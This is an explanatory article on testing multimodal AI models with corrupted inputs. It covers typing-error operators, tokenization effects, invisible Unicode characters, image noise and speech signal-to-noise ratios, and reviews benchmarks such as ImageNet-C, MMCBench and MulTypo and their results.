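# Testing multimodal AI models with noise: corrupted text, noisy images and speech at low signal-to-noise ratios

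## What is a noise test?

A noise test measures how much worse an AI model performs when its input is degraded. The tester takes an existing set of questions, damages the inputs in a controlled way, and compares the model's answers with its answers to the originals. The damage imitates everyday problems such as typing errors, grain in a dark photograph, or chatter behind a voice.

Take one test item for an omni-modal model, meaning a model that accepts text, images or video, and sound together. The item has a photograph of a bowl holding three apples and a pear. The question comes twice, once in writing and once as a recording: "How many apples are in the bowl?" A tester could damage each input like this:

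- Swapping neighbouring letters turns the written question into "How mnay appels are in the bowl?"
- Adding a random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, to every pixel value covers the photograph in coloured grain. This is Gaussian noise.
- Mixing café sounds into the recording, at the same power as the voice, makes the spoken question hard work but still intelligible.

A person would still answer "three" from the damaged input, so the input still contains enough information to answer correctly. If the model's answer changes from "three" to "four", the damage caused the error.

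Each of these changes is a corruption, a controlled change that damages an input but ideally leaves the correct answer unchanged. An operator is a specific procedure for producing a corruption, such as swapping letters or adding Gaussian noise, and its severity is the strength setting. *BRUCE* (2026), a test of vision-language models (models that take images and text and answer in text), uses T(x, s) for the corrupted version of an image x, where T is the operator and s is the severity. A corruption suite is a fixed set of operators and severities applied to an existing test.

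The clean baseline is the model's score on the same items without corruption, and the drop is that score minus the corrupted score, in percentage points. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a suite called SCEval on 273 items that combine text, sound and pictures. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.15% on the clean items and 73.57% under the heaviest visual noise, a drop of 10.58 points.

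The clean and noisy tests have to use the same items. If the tester used clean photographs from one collection and noisy ones from another, a ten-point gap might only mean that the second collection had harder questions. Pairing the items also shows which answers changed. On 100 items, a ten-point drop could come from losing ten correct answers, or from losing 25 and gaining 15. The second pattern suggests that the model was often guessing to begin with. Kang and colleagues therefore check their differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose result changed. Because many operators involve chance, they also average the results over up to three random versions of each corruption.

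### How the damage reaches the model

A model does not receive letters, pictures and voices as people do, and the conversion affects how much harm a corruption causes.

Text goes through a tokenizer, a program that cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has 262,000 entries. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a list of values it can compute with. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that one tokenizer may keep "dogs" whole while another splits it into "dog" and "s". Frequent strings tend to get their own tokens, so a common typo like "teh" may have one if it appeared often enough in the tokenizer's training text. A rarer typo like "appels" will probably break into fragments that have little to do with the meaning of "apples".

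Small errors in text are surprisingly disruptive because changing one letter forces the tokenizer to re-split the word. Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compared the two and found that replacing characters altered the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words at the same nominal rate. Part of this gap exists because character noise damages more words. With 10% of characters replaced, a five-letter word has about a 41% chance of containing an error, whereas deleting 10% of words affects only one word in ten. A typo rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says whether it is the share of words or of characters that receive an error.

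The model divides an image into small squares called patches and converts them into lists of values much like those for text tokens. Most Gemma 4 models use patches 16 pixels wide and allow between 70 and 1,120 image tokens per picture, depending on the setting. Gaussian noise changes every patch, while a black rectangle over one corner changes only a few but may obscure them completely.

Sound usually enters a model as a series of short frames. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the audio encoder works from 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second. Every 10 milliseconds, it takes a 25-millisecond window and records how strong the sound is in each of 128 frequency bands. This produces a log-mel spectrogram, in effect a picture of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Café chatter fills many of the same bands as the voice asking about apples, while the hum of a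 refrigerator stays in a few. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model skips the spectrogram and takes in the raw wave as 640 numbers for each 40 milliseconds.

### Decibels and word errors

For speech, the usual measure of severity is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech divided by the power of the noise. Engineers give it in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale:

SNR in dB = 10 × log₁₀(speech power ÷ noise power)

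At 0 dB, speech and noise have equal power, as in the café example. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 20 dB a hundred times, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. Each 3 dB step changes the ratio by roughly a factor of two. A lower SNR makes the test harder. SNR is normally averaged over the whole recording, so a clip with a high SNR can still contain a slammed door that drowns out a key word.

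When a model transcribes speech, testers usually measure its word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose the speaker says "how many apples are in the bowl" and the model writes "how many maples in the blue bowl". The model has substituted "maples" for "apples", deleted "are" and inserted "blue". It made 3 errors on a 7-word sentence, so the WER is about 43%.

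WER can exceed 100% because a model can insert any number of words. If the speaker says "three apples" and the model writes five unrelated words, it makes two substitutions and three insertions. Five errors divided by two spoken words gives a WER of 250%. WER also treats all words alike, so losing "are" raises WER as much as losing "apples", even though only the loss of "apples" changes what the speaker wanted to know. Because WER counts errors, testers report the damage from noise as a rise in WER rather than a drop in accuracy.

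### What a noise test leaves out

An attacker looks for a change to the fruit-bowl photograph that will make a particular model answer "four" instead of "three", and the change may be too slight for a person to notice. Random noise is not chosen to fool the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines robustness to each for a model f and an input x with correct answer y. Corruption robustness is the average case, the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over corruptions c. Adversarial robustness is the worst case, the lowest probability that f(x + δ) = y for any distortion δ within a small size limit.

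A defence that fails against attackers may still help with ordinary noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested one that other researchers had already broken, and on small images it made random, everyday changes 41% less likely to flip the model's prediction. A good result on ordinary noise is therefore no evidence that a model is safe against attackers.

Removing an input is also different from adding noise to it. Without the photograph, nobody can count the apples, so we learn nothing about the model's vision from a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues argue that removal changes the task. They still use it as a comparison, because if a model does better with no picture than with a noisy one, the noisy picture is misleading it.

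Testing a model with contradictory inputs shows which input it follows. For example, a photograph might show five apples while the text describes three, even though both inputs are easy to read. Kang and colleagues measure this preference separately from the drop in performance.

A noise test checks whether a model fails when its input still contains the information it needs. Such a failure is a fault in how the model processes its input. If the noise has removed that information, a wrong answer is not a fault, and the best response may be to say that the question has no clear answer.

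### From ImageNet-C to MMCBench

By 2000, speech researchers had common test sets of noisy recordings, because street noise and background voices were an everyday, unsolved problem. Image researchers standardized their tests later. They had experimented with blur and noise, but each group chose its own corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed suite, partly to stop researchers from picking corruptions that made their own systems look good.

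ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test. They cover noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital damage (such as heavy JPEG compression). Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test. Its creators discourage training on these corruptions, because a model trained on them would appear more robust than it is.

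AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, misclassified 43.5% of clean images and 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities. ResNet-50, a much better classifier from 2015, misclassified 23.9% of clean images and about 71% of noisy ones, a figure calculated from its published score relative to AlexNet. Noise therefore added about 47 percentage points to ResNet-50's error and 45 to AlexNet's. Across all 15 corruptions, the authors concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed, although larger networks of the time did better. Applying a standard denoising filter to the images first made ResNet-50's overall result worse, probably because it smoothed away detail in images with other kinds of damage. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies this test design to vision-language models and adds more changes of resolution and geometry.

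Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to models that combine pictures and text. They used 17 image perturbations, mostly from ImageNet-C, and 16 text perturbations, from keyboard slips to whole-sentence paraphrases. A later version of the study covers 12 models, including LLaVA and others from 2023, on five tasks such as captioning and matching pictures to captions. Zoom blur, the smear from a camera moving quickly towards its subject, did the most damage overall among the image changes, and character errors did the most among the text changes. For ALBEF, a 2021 model, zoom blur cut the score for matching pictures and captions by 28%, and keyboard errors cut it by 12%. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues concluded that these models are more sensitive to image damage than to text damage. It is hard to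 know how far to trust that comparison, since blur and typing errors have no common scale of severity.

Qiu and colleagues also asked people whether the damaged material still made sense. Ten volunteers each looked at 5,000 pairs of a picture and a caption, with either the picture or the caption damaged, and judged that 99% still belonged together. This supports using the damaged pairs to test matching, but it is weaker evidence for questions about detail, because someone can match a blurred fruit bowl to its caption without being able to count the apples.

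In January 2024, *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) added speech to the other two inputs with a benchmark called MMCBench. It has 23 text, 29 image and 16 speech corruptions. The speech corruptions include added noise, MP3 compression, changes of speed and masked stretches of sound. The researchers ran more than 100 models on four tasks: text to image, image to text, text to speech and speech to text. Each task corrupts one input at a time, so MMCBench does not test the three kinds of input in combination.

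Among the captioning systems, those built on large language models generally held up better than older designs, but a bigger language model did not reliably help. InstructBLIP scored slightly higher with a 7-billion-parameter language model than with a 13-billion-parameter one. In speech recognition, Conformer-Transducer XLarge came first, ahead of OpenAI's Whisper Large. These scores measure how consistent the output under corruption is with the clean material, not whether a transcript is right. The choice of recordings may have hurt Whisper, because half of the evaluation used clips on which a few older recognisers, including a small Whisper model, had deteriorated most. Under heavy corruption, Whisper Large trailed the leader by 88 points out of 1,600 on these clips and by 34 on randomly chosen ones.

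MMCBench also shows that a corruption can easily change the meaning of a prompt, and with it the correct answer. One of its sample captions describes a man in a black jacket and two women standing next to blue corrugated walls. After an automatic paraphrase, the women are "in blue corrugated walls" and the band "stands in the street". A model that drew the paraphrased scene accurately would lose marks.

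Kang and colleagues tried to screen out such cases in 2026. Their annotators examined 19,944 damaged images, videos and sound clips and kept the 16,049 (about 80%) that people could still interpret. The team did not check the damaged texts one by one, reasoning that these remain readable by construction. But one of their text operators deletes words, and a question can stay readable after losing a word needed to answer it correctly. If "How many apples are in the bowl?" becomes "How many are in the bowl?" and the picture shows three apples and a pear, "four" is a reasonable answer.

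## How well do language models read text with typing errors?

Most tests of damaged text change single letters, because a word with one wrong letter usually stays readable. Spelling researchers had sorted typing errors into four basic types by the early 1990s, and these became the standard operators:

- Replacement puts a wrong letter in place of the right one, so "apples" becomes "appkes".
- Insertion adds a letter: "applkes".
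- Deletion leaves one out: "appes".
- Transposition swaps two neighbouring letters: "appels".

The tester still has to decide which wrong letters to allow. The simplest tests pick characters at random, while others copy a known source of error. Altıntaş and colleagues imitate typing slips by replacing "s" with "a", "w", "d" or "x", which are next to it on the keyboard. They imitate scanner errors by replacing the letter O with a zero and the letter I with a one.

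Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, built 15 operators that alter text to resemble chat messages. Nine change characters, for example by doubling letters ("Whatt"), adding stray capitals ("oF") or inserting emoji. Six change whole words, for example by adding slang such as "rofl" or translating one word into another language. Word deletion removes only fillers such as "and" or "actually", so it should not delete the noun that a question is about.

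Tests in Chinese and Japanese need different operators because people usually type the sound of a word, then choose from characters offered by software called an input method. A slip can therefore produce a correctly written but wrong word. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) covers such errors in Japanese. An earlier benchmark, READIN, covers mistakes in typing Chinese through pinyin, its romanised spelling.

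### How MulTypo makes a typo

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program called MulTypo that imitates a typist more closely. It supports 12 languages, each with its own keyboard layout. Given a text and a typo rate, it works like this:

1. It multiplies the number of words by the typo rate and rounds the result. "How many apples are in the bowl?" has seven words, so a rate of 10% gives 0.7, which rounds to one error.
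2. It picks a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. Long words attract more typos, but not in full proportion to their length. "Apples" has a 19% chance of selection and "in" has 11%. With plain length as the weight, the figures would be 24% and 8%.
3. It picks a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, because people rarely get it wrong. The second has 0.1, the last has 0.2, and the weights in between rise in even steps. The final "s" of "apples" is therefore twice as likely to suffer as the first "p".
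4. It picks an operator. Insertion has a probability of 15.25% and the other three have 28.25% each.
5. It makes the change within the limits of the keyboard. Wrong letters come from the keys directly to the left and right on the same row. A transposition must involve both hands, since swaps tend to happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. "Appels" qualifies, because the right hand types "l" and the left types "e". "Watre" for "water" does not.
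6. It rejects any change that would undo an earlier one, halves the word's weight so that errors spread out, and repeats until it has made enough errors or run out of attempts.

MulTypo does not alter numbers, whether they are written as digits or as words such as "three" or "hundred". Zhao and colleagues concede that this makes the noise slightly less realistic. But a typo in a number can turn a maths problem into a different problem, so that even a person could not find the correct answer from the damaged text.

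To find out whether the errors look natural, Zhao and colleagues recruited at least 15 people per language. Each judged 30 sentences, half from MulTypo and half from a naive generator that uses the same four operators but ignores the keyboard layout. In English, people accepted an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences and 4.8 of the 15 naive ones. They accepted more MulTypo sentences in 11 of the 12 languages, and each of these differences was statistically significant. The exception was Arabic, where they accepted 6.0 MulTypo sentences and 6.6 naive ones. Some groups were poorly qualified to judge, because more than half their members were not fluent in the language (9 of 15 for Georgian, and 8 of 15 each for Armenian and Bengali). People can also recognise a plausible typing error without knowing how often typists make it.

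Zhao and colleagues also compared MulTypo with real mistakes, taken from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history. They tested the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on both in four languages. With errors in 10% of words, its score on school maths problems was 53.8% with MulTypo and 53.3% with the Wikipedia errors. With errors in 70% of words, the scores were 38.8% and 16.4%. In nine of the ten comparisons at the 40% and 70% error rates, MulTypo lowered scores less than both the Wikipedia errors and the naive generator. Some of the Wikipedia corrections replace a word with one of a different meaning, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, MulTypo seems to imitate real errors well at low error rates but understate their effect at high ones.

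### What "10%" means

MulTypo counts words. Other suites count characters, and the same percentage then does far more harm. Take a text of 20 words with five letters each. At a word rate of 10%, it gets 2 errors. At a character rate of 10%, about 10 of its 100 letters change. A word stays clean only if every letter does, which gives the 41% chance of damage mentioned earlier (1 − 0.9⁵). About eight of the 20 words will therefore contain at least one error. For a word of L letters and a character rate r:

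chance of damage = 1 − (1 − r)ᴸ

If 10% of characters are corrupted, a three-letter word has a 27% chance of being damaged and a ten-letter word has a 65% chance. To damage one five-letter word in ten, a tester would need to corrupt only about 2.1% of characters.

Word rates can mislead too, because a tester may put several errors into each chosen word. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, change one letter per word. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, apply all four operators in turn to every word they select, which can make "world" into "w0adl". Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, set the rate by character. At a nominal 30%, the 20-word text would suffer very different damage in these studies:

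| Study | What the 30% counts | Errors | Words damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (MulTypo) | words | 6 | up to 6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | words, one error in each | 6 | 6 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | words, four errors in each | 24 | 6 |
| Chan and colleagues | characters | about 30 | about 17 |

### Which tasks, models and languages lose most

Zhao and colleagues ran MulTypo on 18 small open models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. Nine are base models, and the other nine are the same models after instruction tuning, which trains them further to follow requests. The researchers put typos in 10%, 40% or 70% of the words in each test item, left the task instructions unchanged, and showed the model three worked examples first.

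The effect of typos varied widely by task. They did little harm on XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Qwen's score hardly moved at a 10% typo rate, and even OLMo, whose training text is mostly English, lost less than 10 points at 70%. On Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, Qwen fell from just over 50% to about 45% at a 10% typo rate. On MGSM, a multilingual set of school maths problems, Qwen fell from about 40% to 27% at a 70% typo rate, and instruction-tuned Gemma fell from about 48% to 33% at a 40% typo rate.

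Some of the lost accuracy in maths may come from the 200-token limit that Zhao and colleagues set on MGSM answers. A model that used some of those tokens to restate a garbled question could run out before it reached the answer. But the Qwen3 models also lost accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition with much harder questions.

Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not reduce the drops caused by typing errors. In many cases the tuned model lost at least as many points as its base version. This is weak evidence that tuning makes models fragile, because a model with a higher clean score has more points to lose. Giving the models up to five worked examples did not reduce the drops either.

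The study's statements about model size seem to conflict. According to its introduction, size does not guarantee robustness, but according to its results section, larger models are more robust. The study reports each group's average score at a 10% typo rate and its loss relative to the clean score. The drop in points, in brackets below, is calculated from those two numbers.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
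|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9% (2.4) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5% (1.7) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7% (1.7) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

The relative loss shrinks steadily with model size in Gemma and OLMo, but not in Qwen. In all three families, however, the largest model loses about as many points as the smallest, or more. A larger Gemma keeps a bigger share of its score mainly because it starts with a higher score. Size therefore helped in two of the three families by relative loss, the measure that Zhao and colleagues chose, but the warning in their introduction fits the drop in points better.

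Results on other tests are just as mixed. *LANTERN* (2026) found that typos steadily lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and that larger models were not necessarily more resistant. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, Phi-4's score fell by 9.79%, while that of the far smaller Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly. Scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, showed no clear trend, which *LANTERN* attributes to the difficulty of the questions. A simpler possibility is that small models guess most of the answers on GPQA, so typos have little effect on their scores.

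Larger models clearly did better with the heavier errors of Zhuo and colleagues, up to a point. They damaged 30% of the words in GSM8K, the English set of school maths problems that MGSM translates. Accuracy rose from 17.2% for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 45.9% for the 8-billion model and 62.0% for the 32-billion model, but was only 50.3% for the 235-billion model, which uses about 22 billion of its parameters at a time.

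The effect of typos also varied by language. At a 10% typo rate, Qwen lost 17.5% of its score in Bengali and Gemma lost 10.6%, while Gemma's English score rose by 2%. English was among the most robust languages for Gemma and OLMo, but Qwen lost more in English (5.6%) than in French (3.3%), German (4.0%) or Russian (4.7%), so Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that English is consistently among the most robust does not hold for every model. Plentiful training text is not enough to make a model robust in a language, since Gemma lost 11.9% in Russian and OLMo lost 15.8%. The averages also cover different tasks for different languages. Bengali had no version of XNLI, the task that typos harm least, so its average loss is probably slightly overstated. In translation, typos did less damage in English originals than in texts the model had to translate into English.

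### Larger losses, and a newer model

Zhu and colleagues found much larger losses at the same nominal rate. They put one error in 10% of the words and tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B. On average, keyboard slips lowered GSM8K scores by 13 points and swapped letters lowered them by 24. Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" barely lowered scores.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-step maths is the most vulnerable task. Their results for swapped letters support this, but their results for keyboard slips at 10% do not, because PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, lost 16 points on average, more than GSM8K. Damaged numbers may explain why maths scores fall so much more with swaps. Zhu and colleagues found that numbers dominate the GSM8K failures. If a swap turns 15 into 51, a model that solves the new problem correctly is still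 marked wrong. MulTypo prevents this by leaving numbers unchanged, which may be one reason its losses are milder.

Zhu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a proprietary model from 2026. Over four tests, it averaged 90.8% on clean text, 81.5% with keyboard slips and 85.8% with swapped letters, again with errors in 10% of words. With reasoning effort set to high, it averaged 90.5%, 75.8% and 81.8% respectively. Reasoning therefore increased the drop caused by keyboard slips from 9.3 points to 14.7, the largest of any model in that comparison.

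Zhuo and colleagues found the opposite with their four-error words. When they damaged 30% of the words, Qwen3-235B scored 50.3% without a reasoning phase and 68.4% with one. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 74.8%, compared with 69.0% for its chat model. The tests used different models and tasks, so it is still unclear whether reasoning helps models read text with typos.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) tested three models on multiple-choice legal questions with a one-letter error in every second, third or fourth word, to imitate the writing of people who seek help without a lawyer. All three got worse, but by different amounts, and the preliminary results suggest that these differences may be large enough to change the models' ranking.

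### What a typo does to the tokens

The tokenizer of mBERT, an older multilingual model, keeps "doctor" whole but splits "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". Altıntaş and colleagues found that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to typing errors, because one wrong letter replaces a familiar token with unfamiliar pieces. An error changes the tokens less if the tokenizer already splits words into small pieces.

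This would help explain why models differ so much in how they handle typos. When Tao and colleagues deleted whole words, models with very different designs got worse along nearly the same curve, but the curves spread apart when the researchers changed characters instead.

Zhu and colleagues tried to show that broken tokens, and not just the extra length they add, cause the model's errors. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the same 500 GSM8K problems in several versions. It solved 69.4% of the clean problems, 68.6% of those with fillers and 66.2% of those with neutral padding. Keyboard slips produced the same number of tokens as the padding but broke up far more words, and accuracy was 64.2%. This two-point gap supports the theory, although it amounts to ten problems. But swapped letters broke up just as many words as keyboard slips, and the model solved 68.2% of those problems, more than with neutral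 padding.

Zhu and colleagues therefore rely on a statistical analysis of 4,160 examples, in which the amount of breakage was the best single predictor of a correct answer turning wrong, though this is only an association. The size of the losses also varied between experiments. With the same model, test, operator and rate, the drop from keyboard slips was 18 points in the main experiment, 5 in this one and 38 in another on 100 problems. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this spread, so something else about the set-ups probably differed.

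Testers can isolate the effect of tokenization by changing the tokens while keeping the letters the same. A vocabulary that has "probable" as one token usually also has "prob" and "able", so a tester can give the model those two instead. Any change in the answer then comes from the split. Zhuo and colleagues made every character of each GSM8K problem a separate token. Qwen3-30B's score fell only from 94.1% to 91.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 93.6% to 88.3%. Splitting each word at one random point lowered both scores by less than a percentage point.

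Small models' scores fell much further. When the text was split into character-by-character tokens, Qwen3-0.6B dropped from 58.9% to 24.0% and Llama 3.1 8B from 82.8% to 69.6%. Broken tokens can therefore explain a good part of the failures in small models, but most of the loss in large models must come from some other kind of damage.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tracked how this tolerance developed during the training of OLMo-2 7B. They tested the model on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, with prompts split into tokens in both normal and unusual ways. Failures became rarer with both kinds of split early in the main training, then dropped sharply when the model learned from examples of good answers. The model always failed more often with the unusual splits. After training, these splits did more harm than typos, but they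 also lengthened the prompts more, so the two treatments were not equally strong.

### Invisible characters and shuffled letters

Some corruptions are invisible on the screen. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 variation selectors, which are invisible characters meant to change how the preceding character looks. People are unlikely to type them by accident, but some have used them to hide text from automatic filters. Zhuo and colleagues inserted one, two or three randomly chosen selectors after every visible character of the GSM8K problems, including the spaces. The question looks normal to a reader, but the model receives the words as single letters, each followed by one to three meaningless tokens.

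The study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. These are the accuracies, in per cent, from its latest version:

| Model | Clean | 1 per character | 2 per character | 3 per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
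| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The seven rows lie within three points of each other on clean text, but range from 10.0% to 88.5% with one selector per character. Llama 3.1 70B did far worse than Qwen3-30B, a model less than half its size. Larger models did not always do better within the Qwen3 family either, since the 14-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% with one selector and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.8%.

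Qwen3-30B had no trouble with single-letter tokens alone, so most of its loss here must come from the selectors. It scored much better when the researchers repeated one selector than when they drew from all 256, presumably because a constant pattern is easier to ignore. Longer input also lowered its score. With one selector per character, Qwen3-30B scored 43.4% on the problems alone and 5.2% after the researchers put a long, irrelevant story in front of them.

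Inserting a visible letter between characters can reduce a model's accuracy more than inserting an invisible one. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a capital A after each character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than with two As per character. The tokenizer was merging the As with neighbouring letters into tokens unrelated to the original word. When the researchers forced it to keep every character separate, one A was no longer worse than two. This is good evidence that tokenization harms larger models more by producing wrong tokens than by splitting words into many small correct ones, which the models handle fairly easily.

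Lost letters do even more damage. In another test, Zhuo and colleagues shuffled the letters in every word of three or more letters, so that a problem began "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi". DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 90.4% of the problems, and Qwen3-235B solved 71.6% without its reasoning phase. When each of those words instead had four typing errors, DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 16.0% and Qwen3-235B 3.3%. Shuffling keeps every letter of a word, while typing errors remove some and add others. When only one type of error was used, deletion did the most harm and insertion the least, which is also consistent with lost letters causing the damage.

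The result with four errors in every word is hard to call a failure of the models, because many people could not solve a problem made up of words like "w0adl" either. The study does not test whether people could.

### How models recover the clean text

Zhuo and colleagues checked whether Qwen3-30B writes out a clean version of a garbled question before answering it, using the same model to sort its responses. With one invisible selector per character and no reasoning phase, it wrote out an accurate version 22.4% of the time, and 93% of those answers were correct. Its version contained mistakes in 44.9% of cases, and only 28% of those answers were correct. In the other 32.7%, it wrote out no clean version, and 33% of its answers were correct.

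These figures do not prove that copying helps, since a question that the model reads easily is also easier to solve. The researchers therefore told the model to remove the invisible characters before answering. Its accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0%, and to 78.8% with one worked example. The instruction also told the model that the characters were there, so copying may not account for the whole gain. With three selectors per character, the worked example raised accuracy only from 2.6% to 8.5%.

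Rewriting the question made almost no difference when it contained typing errors. With four errors in each of 30% of the words, Qwen3-30B scored 48.7% when it had to rewrite the question and 47.6% when it was not allowed to. At higher error rates, rewriting lowered the score slightly. When the letters were shuffled in 30% of the words, rewriting raised the score by about seven points. Rewriting is useful if the model can work out the words, but it cannot restore missing letters.

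A model that notices an error may still answer incorrectly. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, GPT-4.1 nano began several answers with "Likely a typo", although the prompt asked only for the letter of the correct option. Typos still lowered its accuracy.

Much of the recovery happens inside the network before the model writes anything. When Qwen3-30B rewrites "the" from single letters and invisible characters, it produces the ordinary token for "the" instead of spelling the word out, so it must already have identified the word. When every character was a separate token, the models tested by Zhuo and colleagues neither commented on the odd input nor tried to rebuild the words in writing. The researchers also found that some attention heads, the parts of a model that set how much weight each earlier token gets, put most of that weight on the visible characters rather than the invisible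 ones.

Zhu and colleagues found that damaged words receive more attention than their share of the text would suggest. In Qwen3.5-9B, with letters swapped in 30% of words, more than half of all attention went to the damaged tokens. When the researchers suppressed this attention, accuracy fell by up to 31 points, apparently because the model needs those fragments to identify the original word.

Zhu and colleagues then replaced parts of each model's processing of the damaged text with the matching parts from its processing of the clean text, using 100 GSM8K problems for each condition. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring the clean attention pattern while leaving the damaged tokens in place made accuracy worse. Restoring the clean tokens while keeping the damaged attention pattern recovered 56% of the lost accuracy, and restoring both recovered 71%. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, restoring both recovered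 about half, and neither step alone gave a reliable gain. The results for Qwen3.5-9B were too uncertain to interpret. Zhu and colleagues use these results to explain why spell-checking, step-by-step prompting and asking a model to repair the text first did not consistently restore the lost accuracy in their tests.

It is harder to establish how far the damage spreads through a model's layers. Chan and colleagues compared the internal states of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on clean and damaged encyclopaedia text. Of the six kinds of damage they tested, random character changes and keyboard slips left the internal states least like the clean ones. But a typo changes the number of tokens, which shifts the position of every later token, so the comparison matches unrelated parts of the text. The researchers warn that this mismatch partly explains the low similarity.

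Their work also shows that an average score can hide damage. GPT-2's average surprisal per token, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 3.9 to 7.2 when random characters replaced 30% of the originals. At 50% it fell back to 6.7, even though the text GPT-2 then generated differed even more from what it generated from clean text. Heavily damaged text probably breaks into very short tokens, each easier to predict than a whole word.

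Jain and colleagues made a similar comparison in OLMo-2 7B, but looked only at the last token of each prompt, which avoids most of the mismatch. Early in training, typos and unusual splits both moved the model's internal state far from its state on clean text. As training went on, this shift shrank in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. So the model learns to process damaged and clean text more similarly in most layers, but some of the difference still reaches the output.

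### Models that read bytes or pixels

If the tokenizer causes part of the trouble, one option is a byte-level model, which works without one. It reads bytes, the numbers that computers use to store each character, so a typo changes only a byte or two of the word.

*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) converted Llama 3.2 3B into byte-level versions and trained them and the original on damaged questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible next sentence. When the letters were separated by spaces, the original still scored 46.59 after ten rounds of training, while a byte-level version rose from 48.78 to 56.07. A byte-level version also had the best overall robustness score. This suggests that a fixed vocabulary limits how much a model can learn from noisy examples, at least at this size.

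Another approach turns the text into an image and lets the model read the pixels. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) replaced random characters in passages from LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from context. At the highest noise level, perplexity, another measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by a factor of about 3.5 for the pixel model and 294 for a token-based model. These figures make the practical difference look larger than it is, because perplexity rises exponentially with the average surprise per token.

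Neither approach has replaced tokens in the leading models. Byte-level models handle typos better, but according to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), they still take more training to reach the same level as token-based models and do worse on ordinary tasks with clean text.

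## What does image noise do to vision-language models?

Image noise usually changes every pixel, but each change is small and random, so the objects in the picture keep their shapes and positions. Vision-language models can still recognise large objects through a fair amount of noise, but they do much worse when the answer depends on small print.

### Four kinds of noise

Testers mostly use four noise operators. In this table, x is the original brightness of a pixel in one colour channel, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and y is the noisy value.

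| Noise | What it imitates | Formula | Strength setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | sensor noise in low light | y = x + n | σ, the standard deviation of n |
| Shot | the random arrival of light particles (photons) | y = k ÷ λ | λ, the photons expected at full brightness |
| Impulse (salt-and-pepper) | bit errors | y = 0 or 1 with probability p, otherwise y = x | p, the share of pixels replaced |
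| Speckle | interference in radar, ultrasound and laser images | y = x + xn | σ, the standard deviation of n |

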